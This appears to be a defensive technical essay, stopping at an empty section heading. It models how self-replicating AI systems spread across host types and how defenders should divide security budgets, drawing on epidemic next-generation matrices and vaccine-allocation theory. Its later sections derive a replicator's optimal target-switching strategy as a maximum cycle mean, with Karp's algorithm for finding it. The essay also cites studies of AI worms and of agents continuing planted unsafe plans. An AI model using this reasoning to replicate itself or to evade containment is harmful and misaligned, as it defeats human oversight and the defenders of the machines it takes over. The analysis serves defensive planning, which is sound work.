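# Allocating Defenses Against AI Copies That Move to the Least Defended Hosts

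## How copies spread across different kinds of host

A replicator is a program, here an AI system, that makes working copies of itself on new machines. Defending against one means dividing a limited security budget among the kinds of machine it could run on, to slow or stop the growth in the number of copies. Public health officials face a similar problem when they divide scarce vaccine among groups of people. Unlike a virus, however, an AI system may be able to search for the kinds of machine that defenders neglected.

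The machines differ in how well they are defended and how useful they are to a copy. Data-center servers often have the graphics processors (GPUs) that a large language model needs, but they usually have professional monitoring. Office computers are plentiful and may hold passwords that open other machines. Household devices such as routers and cameras can go years without a security update. Few of them could run a model, but they can still be useful to a replicator. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm whose copies on small devices send their queries to hijacked machines with GPUs. A defender who cannot secure every machine has to decide where to spend money next.

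A *host type* is a class of machines that are alike in how easily a replicator takes them over and in how many further copies they support. Product categories are only a rough guide to host type. A patched server and an unpatched one of the same make belong to different types, because a replicator takes over the unpatched one far more easily.

### The next-generation matrix

Epidemiologists' standard tool for diseases that pass between unlike groups is a table called the *next-generation matrix*, K. Each entry is the number of new infections in one group that a single infected member of another causes. *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts, 2009) explains how to build the table. For a replicator, the rows are the parent's host type and the columns are the new copy's host type. The entry K_ij, in row i and column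 j, is the expected number of new copies on type j that one copy on type i makes during the whole time it runs.

A matrix for two host types, with invented numbers, could look like this:

| | New copies on servers | New copies on office machines |
|---|---|---|
| One copy on a server | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| One copy on an office machine | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose 100 copies start on servers. They make 50 new copies on servers and 140 on office machines, 190 in all. These 190 produce the next generation, with 50 × 0.5 + 140 × 0.4 = 81 copies on servers and 50 × 1.4 + 140 × 0.4 = 126 on office machines. Each further generation repeats the same calculation. The totals are 100, 190, 207, 255, 304 and 365, so the growth factor is 1.90, then 1.09, 1.23, 1.19 and 1.20. If the 100 copies start on office machines instead, the factors are 0.80, 1.35, 1.17 and 1.21. Either way, the growth factor settles at 1.2,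 with four copies on servers for every seven on office machines.

The factor settles at the *spectral radius* of the matrix, its largest eigenvalue, written ρ. For copies, ρ is the reproduction number. *A multitype Galton-Watson model for rejuvenating cells* (2024) gives the same limit for dividing cells, with the t-th power of the matrix growing like ρ to the power t. For a two-by-two matrix, Diekmann and colleagues give the formula ρ = (T + √(T² − 4D)) / 2, where T is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and D is the determinant. Here that is (0.9 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.2.

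Neither host type could keep the copies going alone, since a server copy makes only 0.5 further server copies and an office copy only 0.4 further office copies. Spread between the types raises ρ above 1. Bizzotto, Ball and Britton (2026), in *Bounds on R_0 and final epidemic size*, recall that ρ always lies between the smallest and largest row sums, which are the total copies each type produces, here 0.8 and 1.9. The total for the most productive type is therefore only an upper bound on ρ, and a defender who knew both totals but not where the copies land could not tell whether they would grow in number or die out.

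Many epidemiological papers print the transpose of this matrix, so readers should check its orientation when consulting them. Diekmann and colleagues put the parent in the column, as does the review *Mathematical epidemiology*. Bizzotto and colleagues put it in the row and warn that some authors reverse the indices. A matrix and its transpose have the same eigenvalues, so confusing them does not change ρ and is easy to miss. The mistake matters once a replicator divides its effort among targets, because the shares must then add up along the parent's row, not down the column.

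### The threshold at ρ = 1

When ρ is below 1, the generations eventually shrink and the expected number of copies ever made is finite. When ρ is above 1, the expected number keeps growing as long as fresh machines remain plentiful. A defender therefore wants to push ρ below 1 or, if the budget is too small for that, as low as possible. ρ measures growth per generation, not per day. Diekmann and colleagues point out that a high reproduction number does not guarantee fast growth in calendar time, although numbers do rise over time if and only if it exceeds 1.

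A line of copies can die out even when the average favors growth, because one copy may make five others and another may make none. Morand (2026), in *Multi-type Galton-Watson processes in dynamical environments*, states the classical theorem for such branching populations. If ρ is 1 or less, extinction is certain. If ρ exceeds 1, a line started by a single individual has a positive chance of surviving forever, and that chance depends on the starting type. The theorem assumes that every type can give rise to every other after some common number of generations, and that individuals do not all have exactly one offspring.

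A line of copies dies out exactly when every line started by the first copy's offspring dies out, which gives one equation for the extinction probability from each host type. For the matrix above, if the numbers of new copies follow independent Poisson distributions (the usual model for counts of independent events), the extinction probability is 0.61 for a line that starts on a server and 0.78 for one that starts on an office machine. Most lines started by a single escaped copy would therefore die out, even though ρ is 1.2. The lines started by ten separate copies would all die out with a probability of about 9 percent if the copies started on office machines, and less than 1 percent if they started on servers.

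The threshold is even less sharp in real networks. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated false claims spreading among 32 agents and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents passed the claim on as true. About 20 percent of runs became outbreaks when the reproduction number was 1.20, and nearly 5 percent did when it was 0.64. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of infections among AI agents, a few agents do most of the spreading, and the reproduction number falls below 1 as uninfected agents run out. The spectral radius is best read as describing the early phase, when almost every target is still free and a defender has the most to gain.

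### Earlier uses of the matrix for AI agents

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a next-generation matrix to study how unsafe behavior, rather than copies, could spread from one agent to many. The entry for each pair of model families is the product of the rate at which an affected session passes its state to others, the average time before somebody corrects or isolates that session, and the probability that a recipient carries on with the unsafe plan. As in epidemiology, a spectral radius above 1 makes a large cascade possible.

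Wu and colleagues measured something close to the last of those ingredients. They built 20 test scenarios and ran agents through them on four model services. The agents took harmful actions in 0 to 5 percent of cases on ordinary tasks, and in 40 to 95 percent after the researchers planted an unfinished unsafe plan in the agents' history. This is good evidence that agents can be far more likely to continue a bad plan than to start one, but estimating ρ would also require contact rates and recovery times. Their account also concerns conduct that spreads between sessions, while the models stay where they are and no copy chooses a host.

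Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a hypothetical case with two classes of agent that resembles the server and office example. Each class alone has a reproduction term below 1, but feedback between them raises the spectral radius to 1.092. Controls on outside connections and stored state reduce it to 0.381. This calculation also takes the pattern of spread as an input, but when a replicator picks its targets, part of the matrix depends on its choices.

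### A model with two decision-makers

The following model adds both sides' choices to the matrix. It is a construction for this problem out of standard parts, not a result from a paper:

K_ij = x_ij · a_ij · exp(−k_j d_j), with d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n = B

| Symbol | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| a_ij, the yield | New copies on type j that a copy on type i would make if it gave type j all its effort and nothing were defended | The replicator's skill and the machines available |
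| x_ij, the effort split | Share of its effort that a copy on type i devotes to type j; each row sums to 1 | The replicator's choice |
| d_j | Defense spent on type j, in money or staff time; never negative | The defender's choice |
| k_j | Effectiveness of a unit of defense on type j | Technology and the state of the machines |
| B | Total defense budget | Fixed in advance |

The replicator tries to increase ρ and the defender tries to reduce it. The product a_ij · exp(−k_j d_j) is the *residual spread*, the yield from type j that remains after defense. The number of new copies is proportional to the effort spent on a target, so half the effort produces half the copies.

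How the replicator divides its effort does not affect ρ when all targets are equally good. Niu and colleagues similarly prove that when agents split a fixed communication budget among equally susceptible recipients, the reproduction number does not depend on the network's structure. For the replicator, if every residual spread equals 1.2, every row of K sums to 1.2 and ρ is 1.2 under any split. The replicator gains from choosing hosts only where residual spreads differ, and the defender's own spending can make them differ.

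The spending d_j could fund patching, which removes ways in, or access checks, which make a stolen password less useful. Both reduce the number of copies that arrive on type j, so they shrink column j. Detection acts partly after a copy arrives. If monitors find and delete the copy soon after it lands, it has less time to make others, so row j shrinks. Cutting row j by some fraction changes ρ exactly as much as cutting column j by the same fraction, because two matrices multiplied in either order have the same nonzero eigenvalues, a standard fact that Niu and colleagues also use. A single k_j can therefore cover all three measures.

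The exponential is a stronger assumption. It means that each additional unit of defense removes the same fraction of the remaining spread. With k_j = 0.69, each unit halves it, so a yield of 8 falls to 4, then 2, then 1. The early units prevent the most copies, and no finite budget prevents them all. Vaccination models don't have this limit. Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt (2021), in *Optimal Vaccination*, multiply each column of the matrix by the unvaccinated share of that group, and since the cost rises in proportion to the number of people vaccinated, a finite budget can bring a column to zero. Some security measures also depart from the exponential. Disconnecting a class of machines from the network stops spread to it at a finite cost, and one patch for a widely shared flaw can cut spread in a single step. The exponential is better suited to steady, piecemeal hardening, though it leaves out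 spillovers, such as a login system that protects both servers and office machines.

### Two intuitions about where to spend

The example's matrix arises if every copy divides its effort equally between the two types and the yields are 1 and 2.8 for a copy on a server and 0.8 and 0.8 for a copy on an office machine. The defender has one unit of budget, and k_j = 0.69 for both types.

One natural plan is to defend where spread is highest today. Office machines host 64 percent of the copies, so they get the whole unit. This halves their column and lowers ρ from 1.2 to 0.9. An escape would then die out, but one that began with a single copy on a server would first produce an average of 12.5 copies, counting the original. The argument for this plan is that money is scarce and should go where it blocks the most copies. Delmas and colleagues describe targeting the most connected individuals as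 a common approach to preventing epidemics in networks.

The case for leaving no host type neglected is that today's infections reflect how the replicator now divides its effort among host types, and it can change that division. Suppose that copies on servers switch to attacking only office machines, and copies on office machines switch to attacking only servers. The population then multiplies by 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12 every two generations, or about 1.06 per generation, so the outbreak grows again. But dividing the budget evenly does no better against this switch, because it leaves residual spreads of 1.98 and 0.57 along the same route, which also multiply to 1.12.

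Epidemic theory also gives no general reason to presume that even protection is best. Delmas and colleagues work out examples in which every group is equally connected and the pattern of contact is fixed. In these examples, vaccinating the same share of each group can be the best policy, the worst, or neither, depending on the contact matrix.

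## Where to defend when the pattern of spread is fixed

If copies divide their effort among host types in the same way whatever the defender does, only defense changes K. The defender then faces the problem epidemiologists study when they allocate vaccine. Much of the advice to concentrate protection in a few places comes from this setting.

### The value of one more unit of defense

The value of defending a host type depends on two eigenvectors of K. The left eigenvector v satisfies vK = ρv, and its entries give the mix of copies once growth settles. In the earlier example, that mix is four copies on servers for every seven on office machines. The right eigenvector w satisfies Kw = ρw, and its entries measure how many descendants a copy on each type eventually has. A copy on a server eventually has twice as many as one on an office machine. After five generations, 100 copies on servers become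 365, while 100 on office machines become 182.

A small change ΔK in the matrix changes ρ by vΔKw / (v·w), where v·w = v_1w_1 + v_2w_2 + … + v_nw_n. To see why, change every term of Kw = ρw slightly and ignore products of two small changes:

ΔK w + K Δw = Δρ w + ρ Δw

Multiplying on the left by v turns K Δw into ρ v·Δw, because vK = ρv. That term cancels with the last one, leaving vΔKw = Δρ (v·w). *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links* (Restrepo, Ott and Hunt, 2008) uses this formula to rank a network's nodes by how much each contributes to the largest eigenvalue.

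In the model with exponential defense, one more unit spent on type j shrinks column j of K at the rate k_j. Putting that change into the formula gives the marginal rule, which is a derivation for this problem and not a result from their paper:

rate at which ρ falls = k_j ρ v_j w_j / (v·w)

The best place for the next unit is therefore a type that both receives many copies and produces many. Defending a type does not slow growth if the copies it receives never reproduce (w_j is zero), or if no copies ever arrive (v_j is zero), however well they would reproduce there. The fractions v_j w_j / (v·w) add up to 1, and the fraction for type j is the proportion of a copy's ancestors, traced back through many generations, that ran on type j.

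In the example, servers account for 53 percent of this ancestry and office machines for 47 percent, although office machines host 64 percent of the copies. With k_j = 0.69 for both, the next unit of defense lowers ρ at a rate of 0.44 on servers and 0.39 on office machines. So defending the type with the most copies is a mistake even when the replicator never reacts. Putting the whole unit on servers lowers ρ to 0.86, compared with 0.90 for office machines.

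The rule gives the value of only the next unit of spending, and returns diminish as the defender spends more. The best split of the unit puts about 0.66 on servers and 0.34 on office machines, which brings ρ to 0.845. An even split does almost as well, with a ρ of 0.849. At the best split, each type accounts for half of the ancestry, so moving a little money either way gains nothing. In general, the best allocation makes k_j v_j w_j equal across all funded types, and no unfunded type has a higher value.

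The gap between a node's number of connections and its importance can be much larger in real networks. Restrepo and colleagues examined a university email network of 64,385 nodes and found many poorly connected nodes that mattered far more than some of the best connected. They also removed nodes one at a time from this network, a map of internet routing and a network of yeast proteins, recomputing the ranking after each removal. In all three, removing the nodes they ranked as most important reduced the largest eigenvalue much faster than removing the best-connected nodes, and both methods were far better than removing nodes at random. However, their ranking requires knowledge of the whole network, whereas counting connections does not.

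### Where the advice to concentrate comes from

Health officials rarely know K, but they do know who is falling ill. *Optimizing Infectious Disease Interventions During an Emerging Epidemic* (Wallinga, van Boven and Lipsitch, 2009) advises targeting the groups with the highest risk of infection per person. This advice has a justification for human contact, even though it resembles the error of counting copies. If one person is close enough to infect another, the reverse is usually true, so groups that catch more infections also tend to pass more on. Data on who is infected therefore contain information about both v and w.

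Miura, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal vaccine allocation for COVID-19 in the Netherlands*, turn this into a procedure. For each age group, they multiply new infections per susceptible person by new infections per member, and correct for vaccine efficacy and how easily the group catches and transmits the virus. They give the next dose to the group with the highest product, then recalculate. In a simulated epidemic with a reproduction number of 1.2, the procedure matched vaccinating from young to old when the goal was to prevent infections, and from old to young when the goal was to prevent deaths.

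Even this rule does not always concentrate doses in one group. With Dutch data from October 2020 and enough vaccine for 80 percent of the population, minimizing infections meant vaccinating several age groups in parallel, because each dose reduces the value of the next one in the same group. Miura and colleagues note that choosing the best group for each dose in turn gives the best plan for a small stockpile, but not necessarily for a large one. Their method also requires reciprocal contacts and a stable distribution of risk across age groups. A replicator that changes its targets would violate the requirement of stable risk.

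Reciprocity is also doubtful for computers, since a password stolen from an office machine may open a server that offers no way back. *Worst-Case Scenarios for Greedy, Centrality-Based Network Protection Strategies* (Zargham and Preciado, 2014) describes a ring of computers, around which a virus can circulate forever, connected to a group of computers that have far more links. The outer group can catch the virus from the ring but not pass it back. A defender who protects the best-connected machines uses every defense on the outer group, and the virus keeps circulating at the same rate. If the links are reversed, so that the outer machines can infect the ring but never catch anything from it, a defender who protects the most potent sources also fails.

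Zargham and Preciado prove that, even with weak links in every direction, protecting machines in order of their number of links or their PageRank (a score first used to rank web pages) can achieve an arbitrarily small part of the possible improvement. The marginal rule avoids this failure because each outer machine in the original network has a zero in either v or w.

Filling up the most valuable group first is right in one case, when where a new infection lands does not depend on the type of its parent. Every entry of K is then a product f_i g_j of the parent's output and the target's receptiveness. Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt (2022), in *The effective reproduction number*, show that ρ is then a sum in which each group contributes f_i g_i times its unvaccinated share. Each dose in a given group therefore lowers ρ by the same amount, however many doses have already been given. If doses cost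 the same everywhere and the groups are of equal size, the best plan vaccinates the group with the largest f_i g_i completely before moving on to the next.

### Spending a whole budget

*Optimal Resource Allocation for Network Protection Against Spreading Processes* (Preciado, Zargham and colleagues, 2013) solves the problem of allocating an entire budget across a network, including networks whose links may run in only one direction. Each node has an infection rate and a recovery rate. Preventive spending lowers the infection rate and corrective spending raises the recovery rate, each within fixed limits and at a cost that can differ between nodes. The planner seeks either the fastest decline in infections for a given budget or the lowest spending that achieves a given rate of decline.

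Their method turns both questions into a *geometric program*, an optimization problem over positive variables whose limits and costs are built from posynomials (sums of terms such as 3x²/y with positive coefficients). Taking logarithms of the variables makes the problem convex, so any plan that no small adjustment can improve is the best overall. Standard software finds it in polynomial time.

The largest eigenvalue does not look like a posynomial, since it has no simple formula for large matrices. Preciado and colleagues get around this with a classical theorem about matrices without negative entries. When every node can reach every other, ρ is the smallest number λ for which some list of positive numbers u satisfies

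K_i1 u_1 + K_i2 u_2 + … + K_in u_n ≤ λ u_i for every row i

Dividing each inequality by λu_i gives a posynomial that must be at most 1. The program therefore chooses λ, u and the protection levels together to minimize λ. Recovery enters their matrix with a minus sign, which posynomials do not allow, so they add a constant to the diagonal. This raises every eigenvalue by the same amount and leaves the best plan unchanged. They also extend the method to networks in which some nodes cannot reach others.

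The model with exponential defense also has the required form. Let y_j = exp(−k_j d_j) be the fraction of spread to type j that remains after defense. When the effort split is fixed, each entry of K is a constant times y_j, and the budget constraint is that the product of the terms y_j^(−1/k_j) is at most e^B. A defender who knows K can therefore compute the best allocation even with thousands of host types, and equalizing k_j v_j w_j, as described above, guarantees the best plan.

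Preciado and colleagues tested their method on a hypothetical epidemic spreading through 56 of the world's busiest airports, linked by 1,843 direct flights. Full preventive spending cut an airport's infection rate to a fifth, full corrective spending raised its recovery rate fivefold, and both had diminishing returns. The cheapest plan that made infections decline, at a rate of just 0.001, treated airports very differently according to the number of passengers arriving each year from the other airports:

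| Passengers arriving per year | Cheapest plan that contains the epidemic |
|---|---|
| Under 5 million | No spending |
| 5 to 8 million | Corrective spending only |
| Over 8 million | Preventive and corrective spending |

With a budget 50 percent larger, the best plan gave corrective spending to every airport instead of only some, and the rate of decline rose to 0.342. Spending generally rose with an airport's importance in the network, but some airports received more than others that ranked higher. The costs and rates in this example are invented, so it is mainly useful for showing that no simple ranking by traffic reproduces the best plan.

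The computation is easy only because protection can be partial. Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt (2025) note in *Optimal Vaccination Strategies for an Heterogeneous SIS Model* that if nodes must be removed entirely, choosing a given number of them to minimize the spectral radius is NP-complete, so no efficient method for large networks is known. A security team deciding which systems to disconnect completely faces this harder problem.

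### Even protection can be best or worst

A pair of equally large groups is enough to show how much depends on the pattern of spread. Each member makes *a* new infections in its own group and *b* in the other, so K = [[a, b], [b, a]]. The defender can protect members completely, as a vaccine would, and has enough doses for one whole group or half of each. If c_1 and c_2 are the protected shares, then c_1 + c_2 = 1 and

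ρ = (a + √(a² − 4(a² − b²)(1 − c_1)(1 − c_2))) / 2

The product (1 − c_1)(1 − c_2) is largest when the two groups get equal shares of protection and zero when one group gets all of it. Equal protection therefore gives (a + b)/2, and protecting only one group gives *a*.

| Infections in own group (a) | Infections in other group (b) | ρ with even protection | ρ with one group fully protected |
|---|---|---|---|
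| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the top row, the groups are separate epidemics, so protecting one leaves the other growing at full speed. In the bottom row, every chain of infection must pass back and forth between the groups, so protecting either group stops the spread. Even protection is the best plan when *a* exceeds *b* and the worst when *b* exceeds *a*.

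Concentrating the budget works better in the lower rows because a vaccine, unlike exponential defense, can protect a group completely. With exponential defense and equal k_j, the bottom row gives ρ = 3 exp(−kB/2) however the defender divides the budget, and even spending is strictly best in all the other rows. More generally, if every host type makes the same total number of copies and receives the same total, then all the entries of v are equal, as are all the entries of w, so even spending satisfies the condition for the best plan. The case for concentrating on one of several equally connected types therefore depends on measures that can protect that type completely, such as removing a vulnerable program from all of its machines.

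Delmas and colleagues prove that when groups are equally connected in this sense, vaccinating them evenly is best if ρ is a convex function of the unvaccinated shares and worst if ρ is concave. Convex means that a blend of two plans never does worse than the average of their results, and concave means that it never does better. Moving a few doses away from the even plan has no first-order effect on ρ, so the even plan is at a level point of the function, which is the minimum of a convex function and the maximum of a concave one.

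The eigenvalues of K can determine which case applies. In their 2022 paper, Delmas and colleagues prove that ρ is convex if no eigenvalue is negative, and concave if only the largest is positive. Both results require K to be symmetric, or to become symmetric after rescaling the groups, which is a form of reciprocity. In the two-group example the eigenvalues are a + b and a − b, so ρ is convex if a − b is at least zero and concave if it is at most zero. Hill and Longini had earlier conjectured these results without the symmetry condition, which Delmas and colleagues refute with three-group matrices. One has eigenvalues of about 24.8, 2.9 and 1.3, all positive, yet ρ is not convex.

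Delmas and colleagues find a similar pattern for any number of groups of unequal size, with one intensity of contact within groups and another between them. If contact within groups is stronger, the best plan is to vaccinate the largest group until it has no more unvaccinated members than the next largest, then vaccinate both, keeping their unvaccinated numbers equal, until they match the third largest, and so on. If contact between groups is stronger, the best plan is to vaccinate the smallest group completely, then the next smallest, and so on. The best plan in each case is the worst in the other, so a defender who misjudges which kind of contact is stronger could choose the worst plan.

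Two examples with groups arranged in a circle show what happens without strong symmetry or a clear sign pattern. If each of five equal groups infects only the next one around the circle, ρ is the geometric mean of the unvaccinated shares. Vaccinating 20 percent of every group lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8, while giving all those doses to one group breaks the circle and lowers ρ to 0. If each of 12 equal groups instead infects both of its neighbors, ρ starts at 2. With doses for a quarter of the population, vaccinating every group equally lowers ρ to 1.5. Fully vaccinating every fourth group cuts the circle into three separate pieces and lowers ρ to 1.41, but partly vaccinating every third group lowers it to 1.37. Isolating parts of a network is therefore not always the best plan, although Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt (2021) prove in *Effective reproduction number* that it is never the worst.

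Defenders whose budgets arrive in installments face another problem in the 12-group circle. With doses for half the population, the best plan vaccinates every second group and stops all spread. A defender who had already vaccinated every third group would have put some doses in the wrong places, and vaccination can't be reversed. Security spending is sometimes easier to redirect, since analysts can move to other systems, but a defender can't recover money already spent on replacing old equipment.

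Protecting the same share c of every group multiplies ρ by 1 − c for any K, so the defender doesn't need to know the pattern of spread. If ρ is 1.2, protecting one-sixth of each group lowers it to the threshold of 1. Targeted plans can reach the threshold with fewer doses, but they depend on estimates of K, which can go out of date as soon as a replicator redirects its effort.

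## What a replicator gains by choosing its hosts

A replicator that can choose its hosts could look at the defenses in place and redirect its effort to wherever its copies will grow fastest. Its *best response* is the effort split that makes ρ as large as possible while the defenses stay fixed. The growth rate it reaches is

r = the largest ρ(K) over all effort splits x, where K_ij = x_ij · a_ij and each row of x sums to 1

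Because the defenses do not change during this calculation, a_ij here means the yield after defense.

### Two host types that cannot sustain copies alone

In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, copies on small devices depend on hijacked GPU servers but give the worm more places to attack from. Suppose that full effort produces the following numbers of new copies, which are invented:

| | New copies on GPU servers (G) | New copies on small devices (D) |
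|---|---|---|
| One copy on a GPU server | 0.8 | 4 |
| One copy on a small device | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Copies that stayed on servers would die out, since each would make only 0.8 others, and copies that stayed on devices would die out much faster. If every copy divides its effort equally between servers and devices, all four entries halve and ρ is (0.45 + √2.1225) / 2, or about 0.95, so the copies still die out.

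If copies on servers instead attack only devices, and copies on devices attack only servers, a hundred server copies make 400 device copies, which make 200 server copies. The population doubles every two generations, so ρ is √(4 × 0.5) = √2, about 1.41. The tenth generation has 3,200 copies, compared with about 124 under the half-and-half split.

The growth factor in this outbreak keeps alternating between 4 and 0.5. A defender who compared a generation on devices with the next one on servers would see the number of copies fall by half, even though the outbreak is growing overall.

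### What the best response assumes

The best response requires the replicator to know the yields that remain after defense. It doesn't count what the replicator loses while learning them, such as failed attacks and time wasted on decoys. A defender who hides which machines are well protected may therefore face a weaker response.

The replicator must also be able to switch targets freely. Older worms carried a fixed set of exploits, so they could choose only among machines with those flaws, whereas the worm that Guan and colleagues built composes an attack for each machine it meets. A replicator can't switch freely if it must retool to change targets, if it can move only a limited amount of effort, or if a command structure makes every copy attack the same type of host at the same time.

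All copies must share the aim of making the whole population grow. This rules out copies that compete with one another, put some other task first or maximize only their own immediate offspring. Maximizing immediate offspring can make the population die out. Suppose that, in the example, a server copy can still make 4 device copies but could instead make 1.2 server copies, and a device copy can make only 0.2 server copies. A server copy that maximizes its immediate offspring still attacks devices, so the population multiplies by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 every two generations and dies out. If the copies had stayed on servers, the population would have grown by 20 percent per generation.

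These three assumptions all favor the replicator, so a real one that falls short of them can reach at most r. But the model also assumes that output is proportional to effort, and if half the effort produced more than half the copies, splitting effort could beat r. If output rose with the square root of effort, a copy facing two equally good targets would make 41 percent more copies by dividing its effort equally between them. The limit also requires constant yields, which is a reasonable assumption while targets are plentiful but fails if device copies stop working once a defender cleans the servers they rely on for reasoning.

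### Why the best growth rate is a cycle mean

Finding the largest ρ in a set of matrices can be very hard because ρ is neither convex nor concave in the entries, so it may have many local peaks (Cvetković and Protasov, 2018, *The greedy strategy for optimizing the Perron eigenvalue*). The problem becomes manageable under row independence, which means that each row of the matrix can be chosen from its own set, whatever the other rows are (Kozyakin, 2015, *Hourglass alternative and the finiteness conjecture for the spectral characteristics of sets*). The replicator has this freedom because the targets of server copies do not limit the targets of device copies.

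The following argument combines standard theorems for this problem and does not come from a single paper. Let w_i again measure how many descendants a copy on a host of type i eventually has. This corresponds to what *The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees* calls reproductive value.

A copy on type i that devotes all its effort to type j makes a_ij new copies, each worth w_j. If it divides its effort, the total value of its offspring is a weighted average of the products a_ij w_j, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The copy therefore loses nothing by putting all its effort on the target with the largest product. At the optimum,

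r · w_i = max_j a_ij w_j for every type i

Each type now has one target. A route that starts at any type and moves from each type to its target must eventually revisit a type and form a loop, because there are finitely many types. Multiplying the equations for the types on the loop cancels every w, since each appears once on each side. For a loop of m types, this leaves r^m equal to the product of the m yields. The growth rate r is therefore the geometric mean of the yields around the loop, called the loop's cycle mean.

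No other loop can have a higher mean, because r · w_i is at least a_ij w_j for every step from i to j, and multiplying these inequalities around any loop shows that its mean is at most r. The best growth rate is therefore the largest cycle mean in the table. A loop can consist of one type that attacks itself, so with two types the best growth rate is the largest of a_GG, a_DD and √(a_GD a_DG), which in the example are 0.8, 0.1 and 1.41.

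The proof still needs two pieces, the first of which is that suitable values w exist. Suppose every type can reach every other. We divide all yields by the largest cycle mean, so no loop has a product above 1 and going around a loop never improves a route. Let c be a type on a loop that attains the largest cycle mean, and let w_i be the largest product of the scaled yields along any route of at least one step from i to c. Then w_c = 1, from going once around that loop. A best route from i is one step to some type j followed by a best route from j, as the equation for r requires. In the example, with c = G, a server copy has value 1 and a device copy about 0.35.

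The other piece is that no way of dividing effort does better. For any effort split, each row of K satisfies

K_i1 w_1 + K_i2 w_2 + … + K_in w_n ≤ r · w_i

As in the geometric program, such inequalities with every w_i positive imply that ρ(K) is at most r. Kozyakin proves this for any matrix without negative entries. The replicator reaches r by following the best loop, so r is the maximum. If some types cannot reach others, the same argument applies within each group of types that can all reach one another, and the group with the largest cycle mean determines r.

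Changing plans between generations does not help either. Whatever split the replicator uses, the total value of its copies grows by a factor of at most r per generation. If r is below 1, no sequence of choices can sustain the outbreak. *Growth Optimality for Branching Markov Decision Chains* proves more generally that when a controller picks each row of a population's matrix from a finite list, using one fixed matrix in every generation gives the best growth rate from every starting type.

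Row independence, which lets copies on each type follow their own instructions, is essential here, as a pair of matrices from Kozyakin shows. In one, each copy on type 1 makes two copies on type 2 and nothing else happens. In the other, each copy on type 2 makes two on type 1. A replicator that could give only one order at a time, "attack type 2" or "attack type 1", would have a ρ of 0 under either order, because copying would soon stop. It could double its numbers every generation by alternating the orders. With row independence, a replicator gets the same growth from a fixed plan.

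### Finding the best loop

The equation for r is the ordinary eigenvalue equation Kw = ρw with the sum in each row replaced by a maximum. This makes it an eigenvalue equation in *max algebra*, where adding two numbers means taking the larger one and multiplication is unchanged. Sergeev (2009), in *Cyclic classes and attraction cones in max algebra*, states that a matrix's largest eigenvalue in this algebra is its largest cycle mean, and that this is the only eigenvalue if every type can reach every other. Špaček, Komenda and Lahaye (2020), in *Analysis of P-time Event Graphs in (Max,+) and (Min,+) Algebras*, use the logarithmic version of max algebra to find the fastest and slowest repeating schedules for an electroplating line.

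Sergeev also describes a rescaling that makes the answer easy to check. Multiply each yield a_ij by w_j / w_i. This leaves every cycle mean unchanged, since the factors cancel around a loop. In the example, the table becomes

| | GPU servers | Small devices |
|---|---|---|
| GPU servers | 0.8 | 1.41 |
| Small devices | 1.41 | 0.1 |

No entry exceeds 1.41, so no loop can have a higher mean, and the two entries that equal it form the best loop.

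Finding w by testing every loop would be hopeless for a large table, since 20 host types already allow more than 10^17 loops. Karp (1978) found a much faster method. His paper minimizes the average of weights added along a loop, but taking logarithms and reversing the signs turns this into the replicator's problem. With n types, pick a starting type and let F_k(j) be the largest product of yields along any route of exactly k steps from there to type j. Each F_k follows from the one before:

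F_k(j) = max_i F_(k−1)(i) · a_ij

Then compare the routes of n steps with the shorter ones:

r = max_j min_k (F_n(j) / F_k(j))^(1/(n−k)), with k running from 0 to n − 1

The calculation starts on a GPU server in the example. For routes back to a server, the best two-step product is 4 × 0.5 = 2, the one-step product is 0.8, and the product for no steps is 1. These give √(2/1) = √2 and 2/0.8 = 2.5, and the smaller is √2. For routes to a device, the best two-step product is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the one-step product is 4, which give 3.2/4 = 0.8. The larger of the two results is √2, as before. Tracing the two-step route that produced it gives the loop from servers to devices and back.

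The number of steps in Karp's method is proportional to the number of types times the number of links between them, so 1,000 types that are all linked to one another take about a billion elementary steps. *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-Linear Time* (2023) gives a randomized algorithm whose running time is nearly proportional to the number of links alone. Several loops may tie for the largest mean, and *Computable Ergodic Optimisation* (2026) adapts Karp's method to find every node on any of these loops.

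A replicator might instead improve its plan in rounds. It would estimate the long-run value of a copy on each type, redirect every type to its best option, and repeat. Cvetković and Protasov study this *greedy method* for general sets of rows. With 100 rows and 100 options for each, there are 10^200 possible matrices, yet the method rarely needed more than five rounds. In the GPU-and-device example, one round gets the replicator from the half-and-half split to the best response.

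The method can fail when many entries are zero, as happens when each type attacks only one other. In a three-type example from Cvetković and Protasov, it switches forever between two matrices with a ρ of 10 and never finds one with a ρ of 12. They prevent this cycling by choosing carefully among eigenvectors when a matrix has several. A replicator that adapts by trial and error could get stuck in the same way. A defender should not count on this, because Karp's method does not get stuck, though both sides would still need to know the yields, which is the hard part.

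### The first copies must be able to reach the loop

Copies gain from a loop with a high mean only if they can reach it. *Asymptotic formulae and inequalities for point spectrum in max algebra* (Manjegani, Peperko and Shokooh Saljooghi, 2021) restates a theorem that the best growth rate from a given starting type is the largest mean among the loops reachable from that type. When copies start on several types, the highest of their rates applies, so a single well-placed copy can be enough to achieve it.

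Suppose the example also includes office machines, and each copy on one can make 0.6 further office copies but none on servers or devices. An outbreak that starts there dies out, even though the table contains a loop with a mean of 1.41. If an office copy could make 0.01 server copies with full effort, the best long-run rate from an office machine would jump to 1.41, because that rate depends only on whether a route to the loop exists. But the yield along the route limits how often copies get through, so at most one such outbreak in a hundred would ever reach a server.

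*Stochastic matrices and majorization in max algebra* (2025) notes that a matrix and its transpose have the same cycle means. But using the transpose by mistake reverses every route, so it can give the wrong answer about which outbreaks reach the best loop.

### When the best loop is a single type

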